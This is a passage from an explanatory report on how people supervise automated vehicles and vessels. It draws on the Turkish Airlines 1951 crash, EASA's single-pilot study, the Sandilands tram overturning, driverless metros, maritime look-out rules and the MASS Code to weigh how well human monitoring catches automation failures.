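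| Seconds before the stall warning | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 85–100 | 2,000 | 168 | The descent begins and the engines go to idle |
| 71 | – | – | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirms it |
| 61 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 43 | 1,000 | – | The captain calls out the height, and the approach continues |
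| 37 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully |
| 24 | 750 | 144 | The speed falls below the selected value |
| 9 | – | 126 | The frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 0 | 460 | About 109 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 9 after | About 350 | – | Full power selected |
| About 15 after | 0 | – | Impact |

The pilots had 24 seconds between the speed falling below the selected value and the stall warning, far more than the two to four seconds available in Tempe. But the speed fell most slowly at first, so the problem was hardest to see when the pilots had the most time to correct it. The speed fell faster as the nose rose, from about 1.2 knots a second at first to about 1.9 in the last nine seconds.

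The first officer reacted to the stall warning within a second. He probably pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the captain took over and the first officer seems to have let go. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off, but the levers stayed at idle for seven seconds. By the time the captain selected full power, the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It needed 500 to 800 feet of altitude to recover and had stalled at 400 to 450 feet. Simulator tests showed that immediate full power would have saved it.

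### Why three pilots missed the falling speed

For about the first 75 seconds, the aircraft did roughly what the pilots wanted. Air traffic control had lined it up close to the runway and about 170 feet above the glide path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, and low engine power was normal. The first sign of trouble from the engines was that their power did not increase when the aircraft needed more, and it is hard to notice when something fails to change.

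The late line-up also added to the crew's work. The captain probably made several autopilot selections for the first officer while talking to air traffic control. The crew started the landing checklist late, so the two pilots were going through it when the speed fell below 144 knots. They had just spent nine seconds on the speed brake lever, because the faulty altimeter had turned on two contradictory lights. The captain then asked the safety pilot to tell the cabin crew to take their seats. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that nobody was monitoring the flight path and airspeed. In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored automation well when that was their only job, but here all three pilots had other tasks.

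The pilots had an independent check on the machine, since the first officer's display showed the correct height and the speed reading was accurate. But some of this information was easy to miss. Research cited by the Board found that pilots pay little attention to labels such as "RETARD", and that the moving speed scale on modern displays takes longer to read than the older round dial, where the needle's position shows a change at a glance.

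The pilots knew that a radio altimeter had failed, but no manual or course for 737 pilots explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. They could reasonably have thought that the fault mattered little. The captain also had not practised recovering from a stall warning since he qualified on the 737 about 13 years earlier, because the rules did not require airlines to repeat this training.

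The pilots could have prevented the crash without understanding the fault. Turkish Airlines' procedures required the captain to abandon a landing in poor visibility if the aircraft was not properly set up by 1,000 feet. The flaps were not in their final position, engine power was too low, the speed was too high and the checklist was incomplete. The captain continued anyway, and neither of the other pilots objected. The lapse was serious but not unusual. Research by the Flight Safety Foundation in the late 1990s found that many landings followed approaches that had not met such criteria.

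Boeing had also relied on pilots to deal with the fault. In 2004 its safety reviewers discussed two flights on which a negative altimeter reading had caused the autothrottle to cut power at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because it thought pilots had enough warnings to intervene. It changed a guide that crews consult before take-off if an altimeter is already broken, but did not warn pilots what could happen if one failed in flight.

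### How often do crews catch errors?

In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or a factor. It found that in 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the person who should have objected was usually junior to the captain.

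Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so 80% is much higher than expected if it made no difference who was flying. First officers may find it harder to challenge a captain than captains do to challenge a first officer. Captains may also choose to fly the more difficult landings themselves, which would raise the figure.

Like the robotaxi crash counts, the study cannot show how often monitoring works, because it leaves out the flights where someone caught the error in time.

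In its investigation of flight 1951, the Dutch Safety Board learned of six other flights on which the autothrottle had responded to a false height in the same way. Two were on the same aircraft, on the two days before the crash. All six crews landed safely after switching off the autothrottle, and most switched off an autopilot too.

The seven cases, six of which were successes, are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. Four of the flights took place after the crash. Boeing had sent airlines a notice about the crash within a week, so some of those four crews may have been unusually alert. All four were also on stable approaches, without the extra work of reaching the glide path from above.

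Airlines often lose track of faults that crews handle successfully, because nobody reports them. The crews on the two earlier flights did not record the fault because it could not be reproduced on the ground or had not returned on the flight home. Data from the aircraft showed 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Boeing therefore knew about only some of the cases when it judged how serious the problem was.

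A better method is to watch ordinary flights and count both the errors that crews catch and those they miss. In 2010, the NASA researchers Key Dismukes and Ben Berman reported on cockpit observations of 60 airline flights, which recorded about 900 deviations from good procedure. The crews caught only a minority of them. Most of the deviations were minor, however, and pilots may well be better at catching errors that endanger the aircraft.

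### Automatic landing

Airliners can land by themselves in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye. On an ordinary instrument approach like flight 1951's, the crew must see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet, or abandon the landing. In the most demanding kind of automatic landing, they may not have to see the runway before touchdown, and visibility along the runway can be as low as 75 metres. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in about one second, so a pilot who saw the aircraft was off course would have no time to correct it.

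These landings rely on *redundancy*: several units do the same job so that a failure in one does not cause an accident. With two units, the system can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. It then disconnects, and the pilots must take over or abandon the landing. Such a system is called *fail-passive*. With three units, the system can reject one that disagrees with the other two and continue the landing, which makes it *fail-operational*. Some aircraft achieve the same result with two self-checking pairs of units.

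Flight 1951 had two altimeters, but its autothrottle used only one and did not compare their readings. Later Boeing software blocked the idle mode if the two readings differed by more than 20 feet. Around 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use that software, and the Dutch Safety Board found that even the new software did not always prevent the problem.

Comparing units also fails if they have the same error, as the two Patriot batteries did, according to Central Command. The antennas for both of the 737's altimeters are in a line under the fuselage, and Turkish Airlines suspected that moisture was corroding them.

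Regulators therefore set strict limits on how often the whole system may fail. US guidance limits the chance of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway to one in a million, and the same limit applies to landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. Manufacturers show that they meet these limits by simulating many landings in different winds and comparing the simulations with test flights. Airports must keep aircraft and vehicles from disturbing the radio beams, and pilots need extra qualifications. The first officer on flight 1951 did not yet have enough experience for landings in very low visibility.

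The crew remains in command and must abandon the landing if the system reports certain failures. But near the ground the pilots depend mainly on the system's reports, and regulators accept this because they have evidence of how rarely it fails without warning. Landing is also a much narrower task than driving, because the runway doesn't move and a radio beam marks the way to it. An automatic landing system does not detect vehicles on the runway, so air traffic controllers have to keep the runway clear, which nobody can do for a robotaxi on a city street.

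### One pilot at the controls during cruise

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. This could let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes these operations from single-pilot operations, which it defines as having one pilot in control from take-off to landing and no other pilot in the cockpit.

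EASA wanted any such operation to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and commissioned research led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten and colleagues' report combines two simulator experiments with interviews, earlier studies and a survey of pilots. It covers solo periods of up to 150 minutes, including the time the sleeping pilot needs to wake up and learn what has happened.

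The first experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. The pilots flying alone had a comfortable workload but felt bored. Fatigue was high in 80% of crews, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A tired, bored pilot is less able to watch for a rare failure, even if the flying is easy.

Crews responded to an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. This result is encouraging, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few pilots took part. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after one of them had been asleep.

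The second experiment tested normal flights and failures in an Airbus A350 simulator. Some pilots had a high workload during a complex failure, and almost all participants were concerned about the lack of cross-checking. During a medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows the kind of mistake a second pilot can catch.

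Rutten and colleagues identified three main gaps:

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. Existing sensors cannot match a person's ability to notice strange decisions or a change in skin colour. A member of the cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would be seven and a half minutes away on average. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.
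- **Sleep inertia.** Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot who has just woken should therefore not take control or make important decisions immediately, but several participants thought it was unrealistic to wait during an emergency. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds to act before they can no longer think clearly. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time.
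- **Cross-checking.** Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a second pilot's check on every decision. A pilot who checks their own work may simply repeat the mistake.

An alertness device that required the pilot to respond at intervals would help with the first gap, but a pilot can respond on time and still choose the wrong airport.

Using current cockpits as the reference, EASA concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The research did not prove that removing a pilot is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, including those meant to detect an incapacitated pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. EASA required evidence of safety before a pilot could be removed, whereas Arizona had required none before Uber tested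 its cars with an operator.

The comparison is also weak on the other side, because the report treats cross-checking as a basic safeguard but doesn't measure how often a second pilot catches a dangerous error. Without that figure, it is hard to say how good a technical replacement would have to be.

### How unions and manufacturers responded

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, said the key finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER, a British aviation magazine. A union statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* more cautiously called the finding "not a final verdict". Unions also have jobs to protect, but their main safety concerns match those the researchers found.

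In a separate position paper, the European Cockpit Association warned that commercial pressure must not influence the development of flights with fewer pilots, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. As with the 737-800's autothrottle, Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and correct it.

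The manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They told Rutten and colleagues that the aircraft would also carry systems to monitor the pilot's condition. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

EASA has left open the possibility of single-pilot operations, but AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend them. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need automatic safety backups and systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

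## Trains and ships: rules for a driver and a look-out

Railways have long put one person alone at the controls, where nobody may notice if that person falls ill or asleep. The same problem still delays one-pilot airliners. The railways' oldest safeguard is the *dead-man's device*, a handle or pedal that brakes the train if the driver stops pressing it.

A dead man's device detects only that something is pressing the control. On 31 January 2003 a commuter train derailed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, at 117 km/h, about twice the speed limit, killing seven people, including the driver. An inquiry concluded that he had probably suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had held the pedal down. A guard at the back of the train could have applied an emergency brake but did not.

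A *vigilance device* periodically requires a fresh action from the driver. If the driver has not moved a control for a set period, often about a minute, the device sounds a warning, then brakes the train unless the driver responds within a few seconds. With a one-minute period and five seconds to respond, if the driver collapses at a random moment, the train runs on for 35 seconds on average before the brakes come on. At 80 km/h, it travels about 780 metres in that time.

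A shorter period would reduce that distance but increase the number of warnings. One every ten seconds would mean up to 360 an hour, and pressing the button would soon become a habit. A response shows that the driver was awake enough to react to a sound, but not that they were watching the track or knew where they were.

### The tram at Sandilands

At 6:07 a.m. on 9 November 2016, a tram carrying 69 passengers overturned on a sharp curve near Sandilands in Croydon, south London. Seven people died and 19 suffered serious injuries. The main account is *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British rail accidents without assigning blame. The speed limit on the curve was 20 km/h. The tram entered it at 73 km/h, and would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h.

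Tram drivers in Britain drive by *line of sight*, which means going slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Train drivers often can't do this, because an express at 200 km/h needs roughly two kilometres to stop. Signals therefore show them how far they may go, and automatic systems enforce the signals and speed limits. British tramways had no such systems and relied on the driver to control the speed.

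The line ran straight through about 500 metres of tunnel before the curve. The driver had almost nothing to do for 49 seconds, the longest such stretch on the network. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task for a time, possibly because of a *microsleep*, a brief involuntary sleep. He may also have been confused about his location and direction when he regained awareness. RAIB found no evidence that a phone or anything else had distracted him. He had a good safety record and had driven round the curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015.

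Croydon's trams had a dead-man's control, but a driver can keep holding the handle through a lapse of several seconds. RAIB noted that the trams, like most trams and trains in the world, had no device that could reliably detect a loss of awareness. A vigilance device might not have helped either. With a one-minute period, it would not have sounded during those 49 seconds. With a 30-second period, it would have sounded in the tunnel, but the driver could have responded and then lapsed again in the remaining 19 seconds.

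The curve began about 94 metres after the end of the tunnel. RAIB calculated how much distance a driver needed to slow down from 79 km/h, including one to two seconds to react:

| Speed at the start of the curve | Ordinary brake | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 49 km/h (the tram just stays upright) | 163–188 m | 77–105 m |
| 20 km/h (the speed limit) | 225–251 m | 106–134 m |

To obey the speed limit with the ordinary brake, drivers had to start reacting 130 to 160 metres before they left the tunnel, but nothing distinctive in the dark tunnel marked the place. A driver who regained awareness at the tunnel exit could perhaps have kept the tram upright with the emergency brake, though the heavy rain may have lengthened braking distances. The tram's driver used the ordinary brake instead, about 2.5 seconds before the curve.

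Nine days earlier, another driver had mistaken his position in the tunnel and entered the curve at more than 45 km/h, and his tram had probably come close to tipping over. The operator did not fully investigate until after the fatal accident. Other drivers told RAIB that they had sometimes braked hard there but had not reported it because they feared the consequences for themselves. As with the faulty altimeters on Boeing 737s, each recovery left managers unaware of the danger.

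In 2023 a jury acquitted the driver of failing to take reasonable care. Transport for London and the operating company pleaded guilty to safety offences, and a judge fined Transport for London £10 million and the company £4 million. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the safety operator faced criminal charges.

### Protection that does not depend on attention

RAIB recommended an automatic system to slow trams that approach sharp curves too fast. It also recommended that tramways consider equipment that intervenes when a driver's alertness is low. Letters from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, reported that the recommendations on speed (Stewart, 2019) and alertness (Stewart, 2020) had been implemented in Croydon. Croydon's trams now brake automatically if they go too fast at high-risk places, and their cabs have sensors that track the driver's eyes. ORR later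 closed the alertness recommendation for British tramways as a whole, though this doesn't mean that every tramway fitted a device.

Automatic speed control needs only the tram's speed and its distance from the curve. If *u* is the speed limit on the curve, *a* is the rate of braking and *d* is the distance left, the highest safe speed is:

speed = √(u² + 2ad)

At the tram's ordinary braking rate of 1.3 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed at the tunnel exit was about 60 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. The tram was travelling at 78 km/h. A system that checked its speed against this limit would have started braking inside the tunnel, whether or not the driver was awake.

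This protection works because the curve is always in the same place. It would not help a person lying on the track, whom the tram driver would still have to see.

### Driverless metros

Some metros have largely removed that task too. On lines in Copenhagen, Paris and Vancouver, trains carry passengers with no driver in a cab, and staff in a control room supervise many trains at once. Three measures make this possible:

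- **Segregated track.** Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and vehicles off the line.
- **Platform barriers.** Doors along the platform edge open only when a train has stopped behind them. Some lines without these doors, such as Vancouver's, have sensors that stop trains when someone enters the track.
- **Automatic train protection.** A computer tracks every train and calculates how far each one can safely go. It applies the brakes if a train exceeds the speed from which it could still stop in time, using the same kind of calculation as for the Sandilands curve.

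A metro train therefore doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, because neither should be on the track. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the system can stop the train without identifying the object. Stopping is nearly always safe on a metro because the computer holds back the trains behind, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

These systems can still fail without signalling a fault. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the line, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system had registered the change as complete. A person or camera watching for obstacles would not have helped much, because the track was clear.

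Some of this transfers to roads. A car can use a map to slow down for a sharp bend without detecting anything. But people need to cross, park and unload on a city street, and fencing it off would stop them. A metro's computer can locate every train because each train or its track reports the position, which pedestrians and cyclists do not do. Even railways lose some of their protection at level crossings, where road users cross the track. A separate lane for automated vehicles, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested, would apply the metro's approach to part of a road, but it would not help a robotaxi that has to reach a passenger's front door.

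### Rule 5 and the person on look-out

Ships have no fenced track either, and maritime law directly regulates how they perceive their surroundings. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", in order to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. These means include radar and the signals many ships broadcast to report their identity and position.

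Rule 5 comes much closer to requiring an independent view than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does. An officer who watches only the radar breaks the rule, even if the radar is working perfectly. A small wooden boat may give a weak radar echo and broadcast no signal, but someone looking out of the window can see it.

A separate treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, known as STCW, governs who may keep the look-out. Officers in charge of a watch and ordinary crew members who take part in one need certificates. The person on look-out must be able to give the task their full attention and must not have other duties that interfere with it. On most ships, they may not also steer. In daylight, the officer in charge may be the sole look-out, but only after considering the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and if someone can come to the bridge immediately. At night, a second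 person must also keep watch.

These rules address some of the weaknesses that the vigilance experiments found. They limit competing tasks, and related rules set minimum hours of rest. But they don't set a minimum proportion of small boats that a look-out must notice, and a tired person can stand at the window and notice little.

### The bridge alarm

Passenger ships, and cargo ships of at least 150 gross tonnage, must also carry a *bridge navigational watch alarm system*, which works like a train's vigilance device. The officer has to reset it at intervals of 3 to 12 minutes. If they don't, a light flashes on the bridge, and an alarm sounds there 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or another officer. If no one responds, the system alerts more of the crew.

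At the longest setting, 12 and a half minutes can pass between the officer's last response and the first alarm outside the bridge. In that time, two ships heading straight for each other at 15 knots each would close a distance of 6.25 nautical miles (11.6 kilometres). The alarm is therefore better at preventing hours of unattended sailing than at preventing a collision with a ship already in sight.

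Crews can also leave the alarm switched off. In February 2015 the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground at full speed in western Scotland. British investigators found that the officer on watch had been drinking heavily, nobody had turned on the alarm, and there was no separate look-out on the bridge.

### A master who may be on land

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. The Code, an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), covers cargo ships that software or people on land can operate, with or without a crew on board.

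Under the Code, a human master should be responsible for the ship at all times. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Otherwise the master may work from a *remote operations centre* on land. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

Despite this apparent requirement for direct control, the Code also lets software detect other ships, plan how to avoid them and carry out the manoeuvre, as long as the master can intervene. The master may therefore spend the voyage monitoring the software while still having a captain's responsibility.

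The Code's oversight provisions resemble Article 14. People should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. The Code goes further than Article 14 on timing by stating that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. The override should also work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. But the Code doesn't specify how many minutes are ample, or how many of the software's errors the operators should catch.

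The navigation chapter requires the ship to comply with COLREG, including Rule 5, and requires its navigation system to continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation. The chapter doesn't mention cameras or set a minimum image quality for remote operators. Developers can use any sensors that the *flag state* (the country where the ship is registered) accepts.

The Code is stricter about independent checks in chapters other than the one on navigation. A ship should have independent means of detecting a fire and of confirming it. A person or an independent function should also be able to supervise the stability monitoring system and detect its failures. The navigation chapter has no similar provision for a boat that the software fails to detect. The chapter on software says operators should be able to verify the accuracy of a system's output, but suggests doing this by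 providing "timely indicators of task status". If those indicators come from the same software, the operators have the same problem as the Patriot crews in 2003, who had to check a system through its own screen.

The Code offers more protection when the software does recognise a problem. If the ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, or loses its connection to land, it should enter a *fallback state* that developers have already planned and tested, such as slowing down or holding its position. A ship in open water can often do this safely for much longer than a car in traffic.

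### Legal status and timetable

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. It applies when a flag state decides that complying with the existing rules is impracticable or insufficient. Because the Code is voluntary, it cannot change COLREG or the STCW treaty, which still bind the countries that have joined them.

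IMO plans to collect evidence from ships that use the Code before making a version of it mandatory. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the main steps are:

- **December 2026:** work on a framework for this "experience-building phase"
- **2028:** development of the mandatory code
- **By 1 July 2030:** adoption
- **1 January 2032:** entry into force

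These dates may slip. The main part of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several national delegations considered 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2032 but accepted that it might have to revisit the target for adoption. Its working group had already run out of time to discuss the framework for collecting evidence.

### Does a person watching a screen keep a look-out?

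STCW requires officers in charge of a watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. The MASS Code uses the same phrase to suggest that a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as one of these locations. The centre could be hundreds of kilometres from the ship.

One delegation objected that the Code should not change mandatory watchkeeping requirements, and that nobody had enough experience of remote centres to decide whether they qualify, but the working group kept the text. The objection seems strong as a reading of the treaty, since a chartroom, unlike a remote centre, is a few steps from the bridge windows. A flag state that accepts the Code's reading can approve a remote watch, but another country's court might disagree after a collision.

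Rule 5 is easier to reconcile with a remote look-out because it places the duty on the vessel and doesn't specify where the person must stand. Someone watching live video is using their sight, and microphones can carry the sound of another ship's horn. Ships with fully enclosed bridges already generally have to carry microphones and loudspeakers so that the officer can hear signals from outside.

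Rule 5 lists sight and hearing separately from "all available means". If a camera counts only as an available means, like radar, then a ship with nobody on board has no look-out by sight. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, asked its national members about this in 2017. They did not all agree, but several thought cameras and microphones could satisfy Rule 5 if they were good enough.

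"Good enough" is hard to define. International rules on bridge design require a view across at least 225 degrees. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, or roughly half a metre at a distance of one nautical mile. An image showing this much detail across 225 degrees would have to be 13,500 pixels wide. A single 4K image is only 3,840 pixels wide, so each pixel would cover about 1.9 metres at that distance, and a small boat seen from the front might fill just one. Several cameras could solve this, and so could a zoom lens, although the operator would have to know where to zoom. A thermal camera can also show people and boats that the eye would miss at night.

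The legal case is much weaker if the operator sees only symbols for ships the software has detected, because the software is then the ship's only look-out by sight. The Code doesn't directly settle whether software can keep a proper look-out by itself. It allows a ship's "situational awareness" to be autonomous but still requires compliance with Rule 5.

### What a trial in Japan measured

Remote watchkeepers usually have more time to react than remote drivers. Two ships that are six nautical miles apart and approaching head-on at 15 knots each will meet in 12 minutes, so a half-second video delay hardly matters. Watchkeepers have less time to react to small craft. If a kayak first becomes visible half a nautical mile ahead, a ship at 15 knots reaches it in two minutes.

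Japan's MEGURI 2040 project tested remote supervision on a busy route in early 2022. The container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, with a crew on board and staff monitoring it from a centre near Tokyo. The project reported that the autonomous system was in use for 97.4% of the outward voyage and 99.7% of the return. Orca AI, which supplied the ship's camera system, said the ship made 107 manoeuvres to avoid other vessels without human intervention.

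The whole trip took about 40 hours, so people were in control for roughly half an hour on the way out and a few minutes on the way back. The percentages don't show whether people took over because the system requested it or because they noticed a danger it had missed, nor do they separate what the remote staff noticed from what the crew saw through the windows.

The 107 manoeuvres are a small sample. Even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, at 95% confidence, assuming each manoeuvre had the same independent chance of failure. That would be far too high for a ship that makes dozens of such manoeuvres a day.

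The project's second stage uses four vessels and two remote centres, but IMO gives no results from it. A useful trial would measure the people as well as the software. Researchers could remove some vessels from the remote operator's display while a fully informed crew stayed in charge on the bridge, then record how many of them the operator found in the camera images and how long each took to find. This would be much safer than testing a driver with real omissions on a public road. IMO still has to decide what data countries should report during the experience-building phase, and could include these detection rates.
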